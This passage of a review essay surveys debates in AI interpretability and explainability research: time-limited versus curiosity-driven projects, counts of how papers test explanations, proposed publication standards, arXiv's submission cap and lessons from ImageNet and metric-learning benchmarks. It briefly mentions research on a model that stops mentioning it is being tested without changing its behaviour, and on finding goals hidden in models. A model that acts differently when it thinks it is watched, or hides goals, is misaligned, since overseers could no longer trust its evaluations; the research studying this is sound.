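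In a comment on the Google DeepMind essay, Richard Ngo argued for undirected research because people can seldom predict how the most important discoveries will be used. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone within ten years. Another commenter replied that nearly all progress comes from incremental work. Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it the field needs. But they think researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it, and that AGI might arrive within two to five years, which makes slow research less valuable to them than to someone who expects to have decades.

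Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, replied with the story of Galileo. In 1609, Venetian glassmakers were already selling spectacles, a practical product. Galileo built a telescope with lenses of Venetian glass, and the city's senate doubled his salary because the telescope could reveal ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye. He then pointed it at the sky for no practical reason and found moons orbiting Jupiter.

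The story also fits Nanda's advice well. Spotting ships was a good proxy task because people could check what the telescope had shown when the ships arrived. This gave Galileo reason to trust the telescope before he used it on something nobody could check. A reader pointed out that Galileo hoped to learn whether the Earth moves around the Sun and wasn't idly curious, and Bau agreed and revised the essay. Famous successes can't show how often curiosity leads to discoveries, because few people write about the years that other researchers spent finding nothing.

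Christopher Potts gives more recent examples in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), which lists discoveries about models that later helped engineers build better ones. One such discovery, a pair of components that continue the sequence A B C A B with C, led to improvements in an alternative design for language models. This is good evidence that discoveries can have unexpected uses. But the uses Potts describes make models more capable, while Nanda's team is looking for ways to make them safer.

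The best evidence against a strict time limit is in the Google DeepMind essay itself. Lindsey's team began the Sonnet 4.5 experiment without a task, wondering what would happen if the model believed that people were really using it. Several of the patterns the team tried stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't change its behaviour, so a team scored on such mentions would have met its goal too early. In another project, Lindsey's group spent a month or two on the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" character is before it found a pattern that it could test as a defence against jailbreaks. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not much help before that.

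Nanda and colleagues acknowledge all this. They attribute it to the team's unusually good judgement and its early access to new models, where there is almost always something interesting to find, and they expect few of their readers to have these advantages. If they are right, the two-week limit is advice for particular researchers rather than a standard for the field. Neither side has counted the projects that failed. Finding out which approach works better would require following every project started with and without a time limit, including abandoned ones.

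### Research in 2026

Anthropic's team has continued to publish discoveries. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which relays the team's announcements, lists a paper from April 2026 on how Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions, and one from July on a small set of representations that Claude can report on and reason with. The paper on emotions also reports that the representations it studies causally influence the model's outputs. In May, the team released HeadVis, an interactive tool for studying a model's attention and the kind of custom software Olah and Jermyn had called for. Another note from May, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), is about predicting which features will change a model's behaviour when researchers manipulate them.

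Google DeepMind's team has moved further from circuits. In informal updates, Engels and colleagues describe very simple AI agents that reliably find differences in behaviour between two models. They also report that most of the safety-relevant properties they studied in Gemini seem to come from supervised fine-tuning, a stage of training in which a model learns to imitate example responses. They then looked at removing some of those examples, which doesn't require knowing how the model represents anything.

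## Proposals for stricter publication standards

The teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave advice that other researchers could ignore. Some researchers want journals and conferences to set standards for everyone. They argue largely from counts of how published papers test the explanations they present.

### Counting the tests in published papers

For *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), Nauta, Trienes and colleagues collected 606 papers from twelve large computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 312 introduced an explanation method. About a third of the 312 offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few convincing examples, possibly hand-picked. About a fifth tested the method on people.

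Suh and colleagues searched much more broadly. With a librarian's help, they searched a database of publications and preprints and found 18,254 papers with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these papers also had a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. Three people scored each of the 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the rest included tests of explanations on people. That is 0.7 per cent of the 18,254.

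That percentage is closer to a minimum than an estimate, because the team assumed, without reading them, that the other 18,001 papers had no such test. The search phrases also left out "user study", the usual name for these experiments, so they could miss a paper whose abstract used only that term. Suh and colleagues respond that even if their figure were ten times too low, only 7 per cent of papers would have tested explanations on people. Suh told MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works, that the researchers had expected 30 or 40 per cent.

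*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, to help select 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR) and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each. The stated years are 2023 and 2024, but the results also include ICLR 2025. Based on the model's answers, 77 per cent of the papers proposed a new method and 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness. Only 11 per cent included a user study, and 11 per cent formally defined interpretability or explainability. The model recorded what each paper claimed and did not judge the quality of its tests.

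| Count | Papers | How the team found tests on people | Share with such a test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method, at twelve conferences | Systematic review | About 20 per cent |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 that matched search terms | Second search, then reading 253 papers | 0.7 per cent |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 at three conferences | Language model's answers | 11 per cent |

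These figures don't show a trend, since each team counted different papers and used different methods. The choice of conference alone can change the share of papers with user studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in about 20 per cent of papers in smaller samples from one computer-vision conference and one language conference. They left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

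They checked the language model, which gave more than 12,000 answers, by answering only 25 randomly chosen questions themselves. They agreed with it on 22, or 88 per cent, but with so small a sample the true rate of agreement could easily be anywhere from about 70 to 96 per cent. Errors matter most when the thing being counted is rare. If the model were wrong about 12 per cent of papers regardless of the correct answer, it would label 12 per cent as having user studies even if none did. That error rate is probably too high for user studies, which are easy to recognise. The same rate would strengthen the finding about new methods, because the true share would then be about 86 per cent.

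The figure for formal definitions may miss papers that define their goals precisely, because the question was about mathematical definitions of interpretability or explainability. A paper might define its own goal exactly, such as finding the smallest change to an input that reverses a decision, without defining either word.

### The argument for foundations first

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the field should have decided what an explanation is meant to achieve, and how to tell whether it succeeds, before developing methods. As a result, users have to choose settings whose meaning nobody has specified. Someone who runs LIME must decide how far the altered inputs may differ from the original, and someone who trains an SAE must decide how many features can be active, but neither choice follows from a stated goal. They want more work on definitions, evaluation, practical applications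 and the properties an explanation needs for a given use. They would give new methods lower priority but would not ask anyone to stop developing them.

The researchers criticise methods that promise to help users and exempt research on model internals that mainly seeks scientific understanding, but their counts include such research. Half of the 617 papers also claimed to be mainly about models simple enough to understand directly, which the researchers treat as a separate subject. The 77 per cent figure therefore covers a broader field than the one they criticise.

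They also surveyed people who use explanations, and based their conclusions on the 34 who had applied explanation methods to trained models. Of these, 24 worked at universities and six in industry. Fifteen said they hadn't known how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight hadn't checked whether their explanations were correct, including five who assumed the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. Eighteen had chosen a method because it was easy to use or well documented, and only ten because rigorous research supported it. Even so, 26 said the explanations had helped them moderately or significantly.

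Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that satisfied users may have been more likely to respond to the survey. The peer-review experiment also gives reason for caution, because people in it liked highlights that made their decisions worse. The survey is reasonable evidence that users lack good ways to check explanations. It is much weaker evidence for the researchers' claim that practitioners ignore automatic metrics because nobody has shown that the metrics matter for their work. Twelve of the 34 respondents had used a metric, and the survey had no question about why the others hadn't.

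The researchers turn their argument into a checklist of five questions about a paper:

1. Does it define precisely what its explanations are for and who will use them?
2. Could an experiment refute its main claim?
3. Does it test faithfulness in a way that fits its stated goal?
4. Does it describe a concrete use, rather than a vague benefit such as more trust?
5. Does it test the explanations with people in that setting, or at least with a score validated for that task?

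Few papers would satisfy all five. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which Moshkovitz and colleagues praise for making claims that an experiment could refute, didn't test explanations with users in a real setting. Srinivas (2026) writes in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods* that missing some items doesn't make a paper bad, and that the team's own papers don't always meet them. The second question may be an exception, because Srinivas advises authors to consider removing claims that nobody could easily refute.

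### Whether methods can come first

Moshkovitz and colleagues respond to three opposing views. The first is that the field is too young for foundations. On this view, AI models change quickly and many explanation methods are badly flawed, so researchers might do better to abandon those methods and try new ones than to build theories around them. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that foundations can also be goals and tests for future methods, not only theorems about existing ones.

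This doesn't answer Olah and Jermyn, who doubt that researchers know enough yet to choose the right measurements. A precise goal chosen too early can mislead a field. SAE researchers pursued low reconstruction error at a given sparsity for more than a year before practical tests showed how little they could learn from it.

The second view is that quick empirical work helps people sooner. Foundational research may take years, while someone who tries a new method gets feedback immediately and can improve it. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that foundations could bring larger and more lasting advances and save researchers from dead ends. They offer no evidence for this, but the history of SAEs provides some, since an earlier practical test would probably have saved a lot of work. But Google DeepMind's team didn't need a definition of explanation to run its test on harmful requests, so the episode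 supports better evaluation much more than settling definitions first.

Deep learning is the main example for the third view, that foundations can emerge from ad hoc methods. Engineers found network designs and training procedures that worked well before anyone could explain why, and the theory is still incomplete. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of success in the accuracy of its predictions. They say explanation research has no such measure, so more ad hoc methods will probably add to the confusion.

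Much of the evidence on automatic scores supports stricter publication standards. Faithfulness metrics can rank the same methods in opposite orders, and some sparse autoencoder (SAE) scores give a different winner each time researchers repeat the training. Engineers would stop using a measure of prediction accuracy that was this inconsistent.

But some tests of explanations give a clear signal. When people predicted how a model would classify wolves and huskies, GradCAM helped them far more than the plain gradient did. Researchers can also count how often a team finds a goal that colleagues have hidden in a model, or measure how well a probe detects harmful requests. Each of these tests measures success at a single task, as prediction accuracy does, and researchers designed them without agreeing on what an explanation is. The reply is therefore a good argument for testing methods on such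 tasks, but a weaker one for putting definitions first. The lack of a signal would also be a problem for foundational work, since researchers would need some way to tell whether a new definition was an improvement.

Srinivas hopes that the field will eventually agree on one well-defined challenge, as computer vision did with ImageNet.

### A second method, a card or a ready-made study

Elangovan and Ting (2026) propose a narrower requirement in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*. They want conferences and medical-imaging journals to require results from at least two attribution methods with different mathematical foundations. The rule would apply to papers that evaluate whether explanations are stable, faithful or trustworthy. Authors who used only one method would have to limit their claims to that method.

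Their evidence comes from three networks trained to sort chest X-rays into five classes. For each network, they compared saliency maps from two points in training and scored the overlap from 0 to 1. They used only images that all three networks classified correctly at both points, so changes in the maps couldn't come from corrected mistakes.

| Network | Overlap with LayerCAM | Overlap with Grad-CAM++ |
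| --- | --- | --- |
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

Which network gives the most stable explanations depends on the attribution method, although ResNet50V2 ranks last with both methods. A hospital that wanted stable explanations could therefore choose a different network depending on which method's results it saw. Elangovan and Ting also want makers of medical devices to tell regulators which attribution method they use, and to validate the device again if they change the method.

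Running a second explanation method would take most authors little extra work, because they can apply it to a network they have already trained. But they could follow the rule without learning much. LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are both related to Grad-CAM and use gradients at the same layer, yet Elangovan and Ting consider them different enough. An author could also try several pairs of methods and report only a pair that agrees.

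In *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (2026), Gipiškis and Kurasova propose that anyone who introduces a metric fill in a card with 12 fields. These include the property the metric should measure, its assumptions, its known failures and how a method could get a good score without being any better. In their sample card for the deletion metric, they warn that a method could score well by highlighting pixels whose removal merely makes the image look unnatural.

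They expect the cards to add "minimal overhead", which is realistic if authors only write down what they already know. But one field covers the metric's sensitivity, its stability and its agreement with related metrics. Collecting such evidence could be a research project in itself, as it was for MetaQuantus. The cards could also leave basic confusions in place. The sample card treats a high deletion score as good, but it cites the version by Petsiuk and colleagues, in which a low score is good. No field records which direction is better. Most authors would never fill in a card, since only 17 per cent of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues counted proposed a metric.

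A third proposal would make experiments with people easier to design. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, describes three study designs from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, that other researchers could adapt. In the first, nurses decide which patient should get the only free bed in intensive care, first alone and then with a model's ranking. One group sees only the ranking, while two others also see explanations, each of a different kind. The model is right in 80 per cent of cases, so researchers can check whether nurses overrule it when it is wrong. In the second, medical experts correct a model's classifications of 20 tumour images, about three of which the model has misclassified. In the third, people judge the fairness of a hiring model.

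An author who used the intensive-care design would save some planning but would still have to recruit enough nurses for three groups and obtain realistic patient data. The design also lacks a placebo explanation. Stumpf and colleagues suggest that online volunteers could play job applicants in the hiring study, but note that hiring managers would be harder to replace.

None of these proposals, including the five-question checklist, names a journal or conference that has adopted it. Voluntary advice may not change much. Of the 253 papers that Suh and colleagues scored, 11 cited a 2017 paper by Miller and colleagues that had pointed out the lack of tests on people. Only six of the 11 included such a test, about the same proportion as in the whole group. Evidence that standards would speed up research is scarce. *Bridging the Gap in XAI* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) says that the lack of standard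 metrics holds the field back, but it doesn't measure the effect.

### Small improvements and safe work

Moshkovitz and colleagues expect foundational work to achieve more than "any sequence of incremental method tweaks". But a small improvement can be worth publishing if other researchers can tell that it is real and build on it. EAP-IG was a small change to EAP, but its higher CPR was consistent, and two of the three circuit teams in the 2025 competition built on its scores. A new SAE's higher TPP score, however, may be noise, and a better deletion score may depend on how researchers filled in the deleted pixels. The size of an improvement matters less than whether the measure is precise and tracks something people care about.

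*Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI researchers tend to equate rigour with correct methods and extensive testing on many benchmarks and metrics. Such tests reveal little about which improvements would be useful in practice. The paper also urges researchers to examine their background assumptions, define their concepts clearly and draw only conclusions that the evidence supports, but it deliberately avoids turning these ideas into rigid criteria.

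A rigid checklist could favour safe work, although none of these proposals includes a test of whether it would. Someone with a new variant of counterfactual explanation could satisfy most of the five questions by borrowing an established definition, standard tests and a familiar application such as loan refusals. Moshkovitz and colleagues use counterfactual explanations as their main example of a well-defined goal, but Stefanowski observed that many of these methods optimise the same metrics their authors report. A clear definition evidently doesn't prevent a series of small gains that may amount to little overall progress.

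The first researchers to apply SAEs to language models had no agreed definition of a feature and no established application to use. A strict reviewer with the checklist might have rejected their papers. The value of the research that followed is still disputed, so it is unclear whether that would have been a loss. The checklist could protect unusual work by letting authors explain why an item doesn't apply, as the cards do. Méloux and colleagues' exemption for exploratory research has the same purpose.

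Researchers do get some credit for work on evaluation. The 17 per cent of papers that proposed a metric had all passed peer review at leading conferences, and ICML accepted the papers by Moshkovitz and colleagues and Elangovan and Ting. But a new metric is itself novel, and it is harder to get credit for carefully applying known tests to known methods, especially when the methods fail. Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to treat evaluation design and clear problem statements as contributions, even in papers that propose no new method.

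Reviewers may be only part of the problem. In 2023, Srinivas and colleagues organised a workshop on practical uses of explanations. Srinivas recalls that they were surprised by how few papers on applications they received. A welcoming venue wasn't enough to attract more of them, perhaps because researchers plan projects with the main conferences in mind.

### When papers become cheap to produce

These proposals came as papers were becoming much easier to write. AI researchers usually post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive with volunteer moderators. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The previous doubling had taken about eight years. Boboris attributes part of the growth to AI tools that make some research tasks faster. Submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more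 than sixfold between September 2024 and September 2026.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv temporarily limited each person to two submissions a month, including rejected ones, while it improves its moderation. It complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and, according to 闻乐 (2026), of "salami papers", which slice one study into several. These complaints show that the number of papers has become an even worse measure of progress, but they cover every science and don't show how many papers on explanation methods are thin.

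AI also weakens any standard that authors can meet with extra text or a little computing, because it makes that work easier. Gipiškis and Kurasova suggest that language models could draft the factual parts of their cards, leaving the author to fill in judgements such as the risk of gaming. An AI agent could probably run a second attribution method without much help. A requirement to test explanations with the intended users would still demand effort, because recruiting people such as intensive-care nurses is as hard as ever. It would also exclude researchers who can't reach those users.

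The cap avoids this problem by limiting the number of submissions, whatever their quality. Avasthi (2026) objects that it makes the flow of science depend on how much time moderators have, rather than on how much research people are doing. Large teams can also easily get around the cap because, as telescoper (2026) points out, it applies to the submitter and not to every author.

The monthly cap encourages someone working alone to combine thin papers into one substantial study. It also discourages them from submitting short corrections, such as Sundararajan and Taly's useful note on the saliency-map test, because a correction uses as much of the allowance as a major paper.

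## How benchmarks changed the pace of other machine learning research

Nobody has measured how stricter standards affect the pace of explanation research, so people who argue about it often point to other parts of machine learning, especially the competition based on the ImageNet photographs. These fields have longer histories, and researchers in some of them have gone back to check whether the progress was real.

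### One score for image recognition

The ImageNet competition ran from 2010 to 2017, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Entrants trained their models on the same labelled photographs, and the organisers tested the models on others. Under the usual score, a model made five guesses about each photograph and was wrong if none matched the label.

In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet competition with an error rate more than 10 percentage points below that of any competitor. Koch and Peterson (2024) point out in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that its design closely resembled a network from 1989, but graphics cards let its creators train 60 million weights instead of 10,000. Seven years later, the best model in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) had an error rate of 3.8 percent.

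A shared score let researchers build on small improvements. Suppose one team changes a layer and reduces the error from 6.0 to 5.7 per cent. Another team can confirm the figure on the same photographs and add its own change, without arguing about what counts as an error. A large improvement also attracts attention. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson says that many researchers looked down on deep learning until it did strikingly well on a benchmark they understood. He thinks the field might otherwise have taken many more years to accept it.

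It is hard to tell how much ImageNet sped up research by scoring methods, because it also supplied 1.3 million labelled images to train them on. No academic dataset had been nearly as large, and large neural networks benefited from the extra data more than other methods did. Benchmarks for explanation methods mostly supply a test but no training data.

### How benchmarking sped up AI and narrowed it

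Koch and Peterson trace this way of working to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. For three decades, DARPA gave leading AI researchers large grants with few conditions. The researchers disagreed about what intelligence was, demonstrated their ideas on toy problems and promised too much. By the late 1980s, much of this funding was gone.

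In 1985, a DARPA manager proposed funding speech recognition through a contest. Each system would transcribe recordings that were new to it, the one with the most correct words would win the grant, and all the teams would have to share their methods. The first contest, in 1987, compared a system of hand-written rules with a statistical method from the 1960s that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical method won narrowly that year and decisively the next, when five more teams took part. Counting correct words is a crude measure that ignores meaning, but the contests settled in two years a dispute that researchers had not resolved by arguing.

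Other areas of AI copied the format, and eventually a paper usually needed a record score to get into a major conference. Koch and Peterson argue that this made AI research much faster because a score is quick to calculate, easy to check and easy to understand. It also made the research narrower, because if a career depends on record scores, the safest project is a small change to the method that holds the record.

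Their evidence comes from 45 interviews, archives, and 90,000 papers published at 14 conferences between 1993 and 2018. They searched the papers for terms linked to five approaches to AI and estimated the rate at which new papers on each appeared. The rate for deep learning began rising sharply in 2013. The rates for the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of a fast-growing field shrank.

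The interviews and counts show that benchmarking, rapid progress and a narrowing of research occurred together, but they can't isolate the effect of benchmarking. Koch and Peterson also point to graphics cards, larger datasets and the interests of big technology companies. Researchers might have abandoned the other approaches anyway because deep learning worked better.

The contests also helped two unfashionable ideas, one in 1987 and one in 2012. Both ideas were decades old, and their supporters had kept working on them through years when the ideas weren't winning. A benchmark can show that a neglected idea has matured, but it doesn't give people a reason to work on the idea before then.

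Benchmarking helped to create the problem that explanation methods are meant to solve, because it led researchers to put less weight on explainability. In the 1980s and early 1990s, AI researchers favoured methods such as decision trees, which people can read, but accuracy scores don't measure readability. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that deep learning models were so opaque that it became harder to judge them by anything except their scores.

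### Why rankings held up when scores did not

Thousands of researchers tuned their models on the same ImageNet test photographs for years, so the scores might have reflected familiarity with those photographs rather than real ability. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* tested this by collecting new photographs in the same way as the originals. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new photographs, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

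The order of the models hardly changed, however. On another version of the new test, where scores fell by a point or less, none of the 13 best models moved more than one place. Models that did better on the old photographs also did better on the new ones, by even wider margins. The researchers concluded that scores had fallen probably because the new photographs were slightly harder, not because years of tuning had spoiled the old test.

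Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who wrote the 2025 book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, argues that benchmarks worked mainly because they reliably rank models, even though they don't reliably measure how good a model is. In an essay with the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he describes an extreme test of those rankings. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy material from the web that resembles ImageNet only in size, and trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

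Model rankings can also stay accurate when some labels are wrong, because wrong labels tend to lower every model's score. Hardt's research group reports in *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that when the people labelling the data are unreliable, it is best to collect only one label per item. The effort saved can go into labelling more items.

By October 2026, Hardt believed that benchmarks were "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable", in the words of Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). One of the three reasons in Hardt's essay is that language models train on much of the internet, so nobody knows how much each has been trained for a given test, and a worse model may score higher because its training prepared it better. Hardt suggests training every model on the same examples of the task before testing it. *Test-time RL alignment exposes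 task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) tried a version of this that needs hardly any training data, and models' rankings on two sets of mathematics problems became much more similar.

Another reason is that modern benchmarks combine many tasks into one ranking. As with combining votes in an election, every method of doing this has faults. Adding a few weak models to a popular benchmark can change which strong model comes first. The last reason is that researchers are running out of ways to test models that are better than the people evaluating them. Language models can act as judges, but they favour their own output. When the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best statistical correction for this bias helps no more than doubling the number of human labels would.

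### Progress that mostly disappeared

In 2018, Sculley and colleagues argued that machine learning had advanced faster than its standards of evidence, and gave examples where a lack of rigour had slowed progress. The 2019 ImageNet results were better than that warning might suggest. Other fields did worse, and metric learning is one of the clearest examples.

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, so that someone can search for other photographs of the same product, for example. Researchers mostly competed to design better loss functions, the formulas that training is meant to minimise. New papers often reported accuracy more than twice that of the contrastive loss and nearly 50 per cent above that of the triplet loss. The contrastive loss dates from 2006, and *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) dates the triplet loss to the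 same year.

Musgrave and colleagues retested 14 methods under equal conditions. They started every method from the same network, tried 50 settings for each without looking at the test images, and averaged the results of ten final training runs. The table gives the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same class.

| Loss function | Year | Birds | Cars | Products |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
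| No metric learning | – | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| ProxyNCA | 2017 | 65.7 | 83.6 | 75.9 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |

On birds, the contrastive loss beat every newer method. On cars and products, the best newer methods beat it by 3.7 and 3.1 points. Those gains exceed the margins of error, so the field made some progress in 13 years, but the improvement was less than 5 per cent rather than more than 100. CosFace and ArcFace, which did best on cars and products, came from face recognition, and metric-learning papers had consistently left them out of their comparisons.

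Metric learning already had shared datasets and a shared score, but a benchmark alone didn't prevent unreliable comparisons between methods. Musgrave and colleagues found that some of the low scores reported for older loss functions seemed to come from a 2016 paper that had implemented those functions badly. Most later papers copied the scores instead of running the older loss functions again. Many papers also chose their settings by checking accuracy on the test images.

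Others changed the network along with the loss. One widely cited 2017 paper used the ResNet50 network, while its competitors had used GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50 already scored 43.5 on cars, compared with 33.9 for GoogleNet. To show that a loss function is better, researchers have to keep everything else the same, whereas ImageNet entrants could change everything at once because they were competing to build the best complete system.

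Fair tuning took a lot of computation, because each of the 50 settings required training four networks, or 200 for every method on every dataset. If reviewers had demanded this from the start, researchers would have published fewer loss functions, but these results suggest that they would have lost little. They would also have avoided some false theories, because many papers explained mathematically why their loss was better when it wasn't. Musgrave and colleagues list similar re-examinations of recommender systems, information retrieval, methods for shrinking networks and other subjects.

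Explanation research has had the same trouble, since weak baselines made sparse autoencoders look better than they were.

### Whether explanation research could have its own ImageNet

The speech and image benchmarks were productive partly because researchers agreed on a target, scoring an entry took little effort, and models with better scores were more useful.

DARPA's contestants never agreed on what intelligence was, but they could still work toward a shared target because the funder chose a task and paid the winner. This weakens the argument that explanation researchers must define what counts as an explanation before they can make progress, but nobody has DARPA's power over them. They also disagree about which question an explanation should answer, so a benchmark would have to be built around one question, as the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) was for circuits.

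Explanation research can easily meet the condition of fast scoring, since a computer can run a deletion test in seconds. ImageNet was best at ranking models, and its ranking still holds despite wrong labels because a wrong label lowers nearly every model's score. But errors in deletion tests favour particular methods, such as those that produce smooth maps, so explanation scores are least reliable for ranking.

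Researchers could run the equivalent of the ImageNot experiment by ranking explanation methods on one model and dataset, then checking whether the order holds on very different ones. If it doesn't, small gains in that score are not a sound basis for further research. But a stable order wouldn't prove that the score was right, because a score that rates smooth maps too highly could produce the same wrong order everywhere.

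ImageNet includes tasks few people need a computer for, such as telling dog breeds apart, but Hardt notes that models that did better on it generally did better on other datasets too. Deletion scores, by contrast, are weak evidence of whether saliency maps help people, and experiments that measure this directly are much slower.

Designers of language model tests now face a similar choice. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that text-only tasks that are easy to grade and take experts a few hours no longer work as benchmarks because models have mastered them, so new benchmarks will have to give up at least one of these features. Higher scores on ImageNet's original labels had also begun to mean less. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) collected better labels and found that several models already matched them more closely than the original labels did.

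Srinivas, one of the researchers behind the 2026 call for firmer foundations, hopes for an ImageNet of explainability, although the paper rejects a single universal benchmark. Both are possible if each use of explanations gets its own benchmark. One might test whether explanations help people find a goal that someone has hidden in a model, and another whether they help loan officers catch wrongful refusals. Hardt's comparison with elections is a reason to keep the results separate, because the winner of a combined ranking could depend on which weak methods were included.
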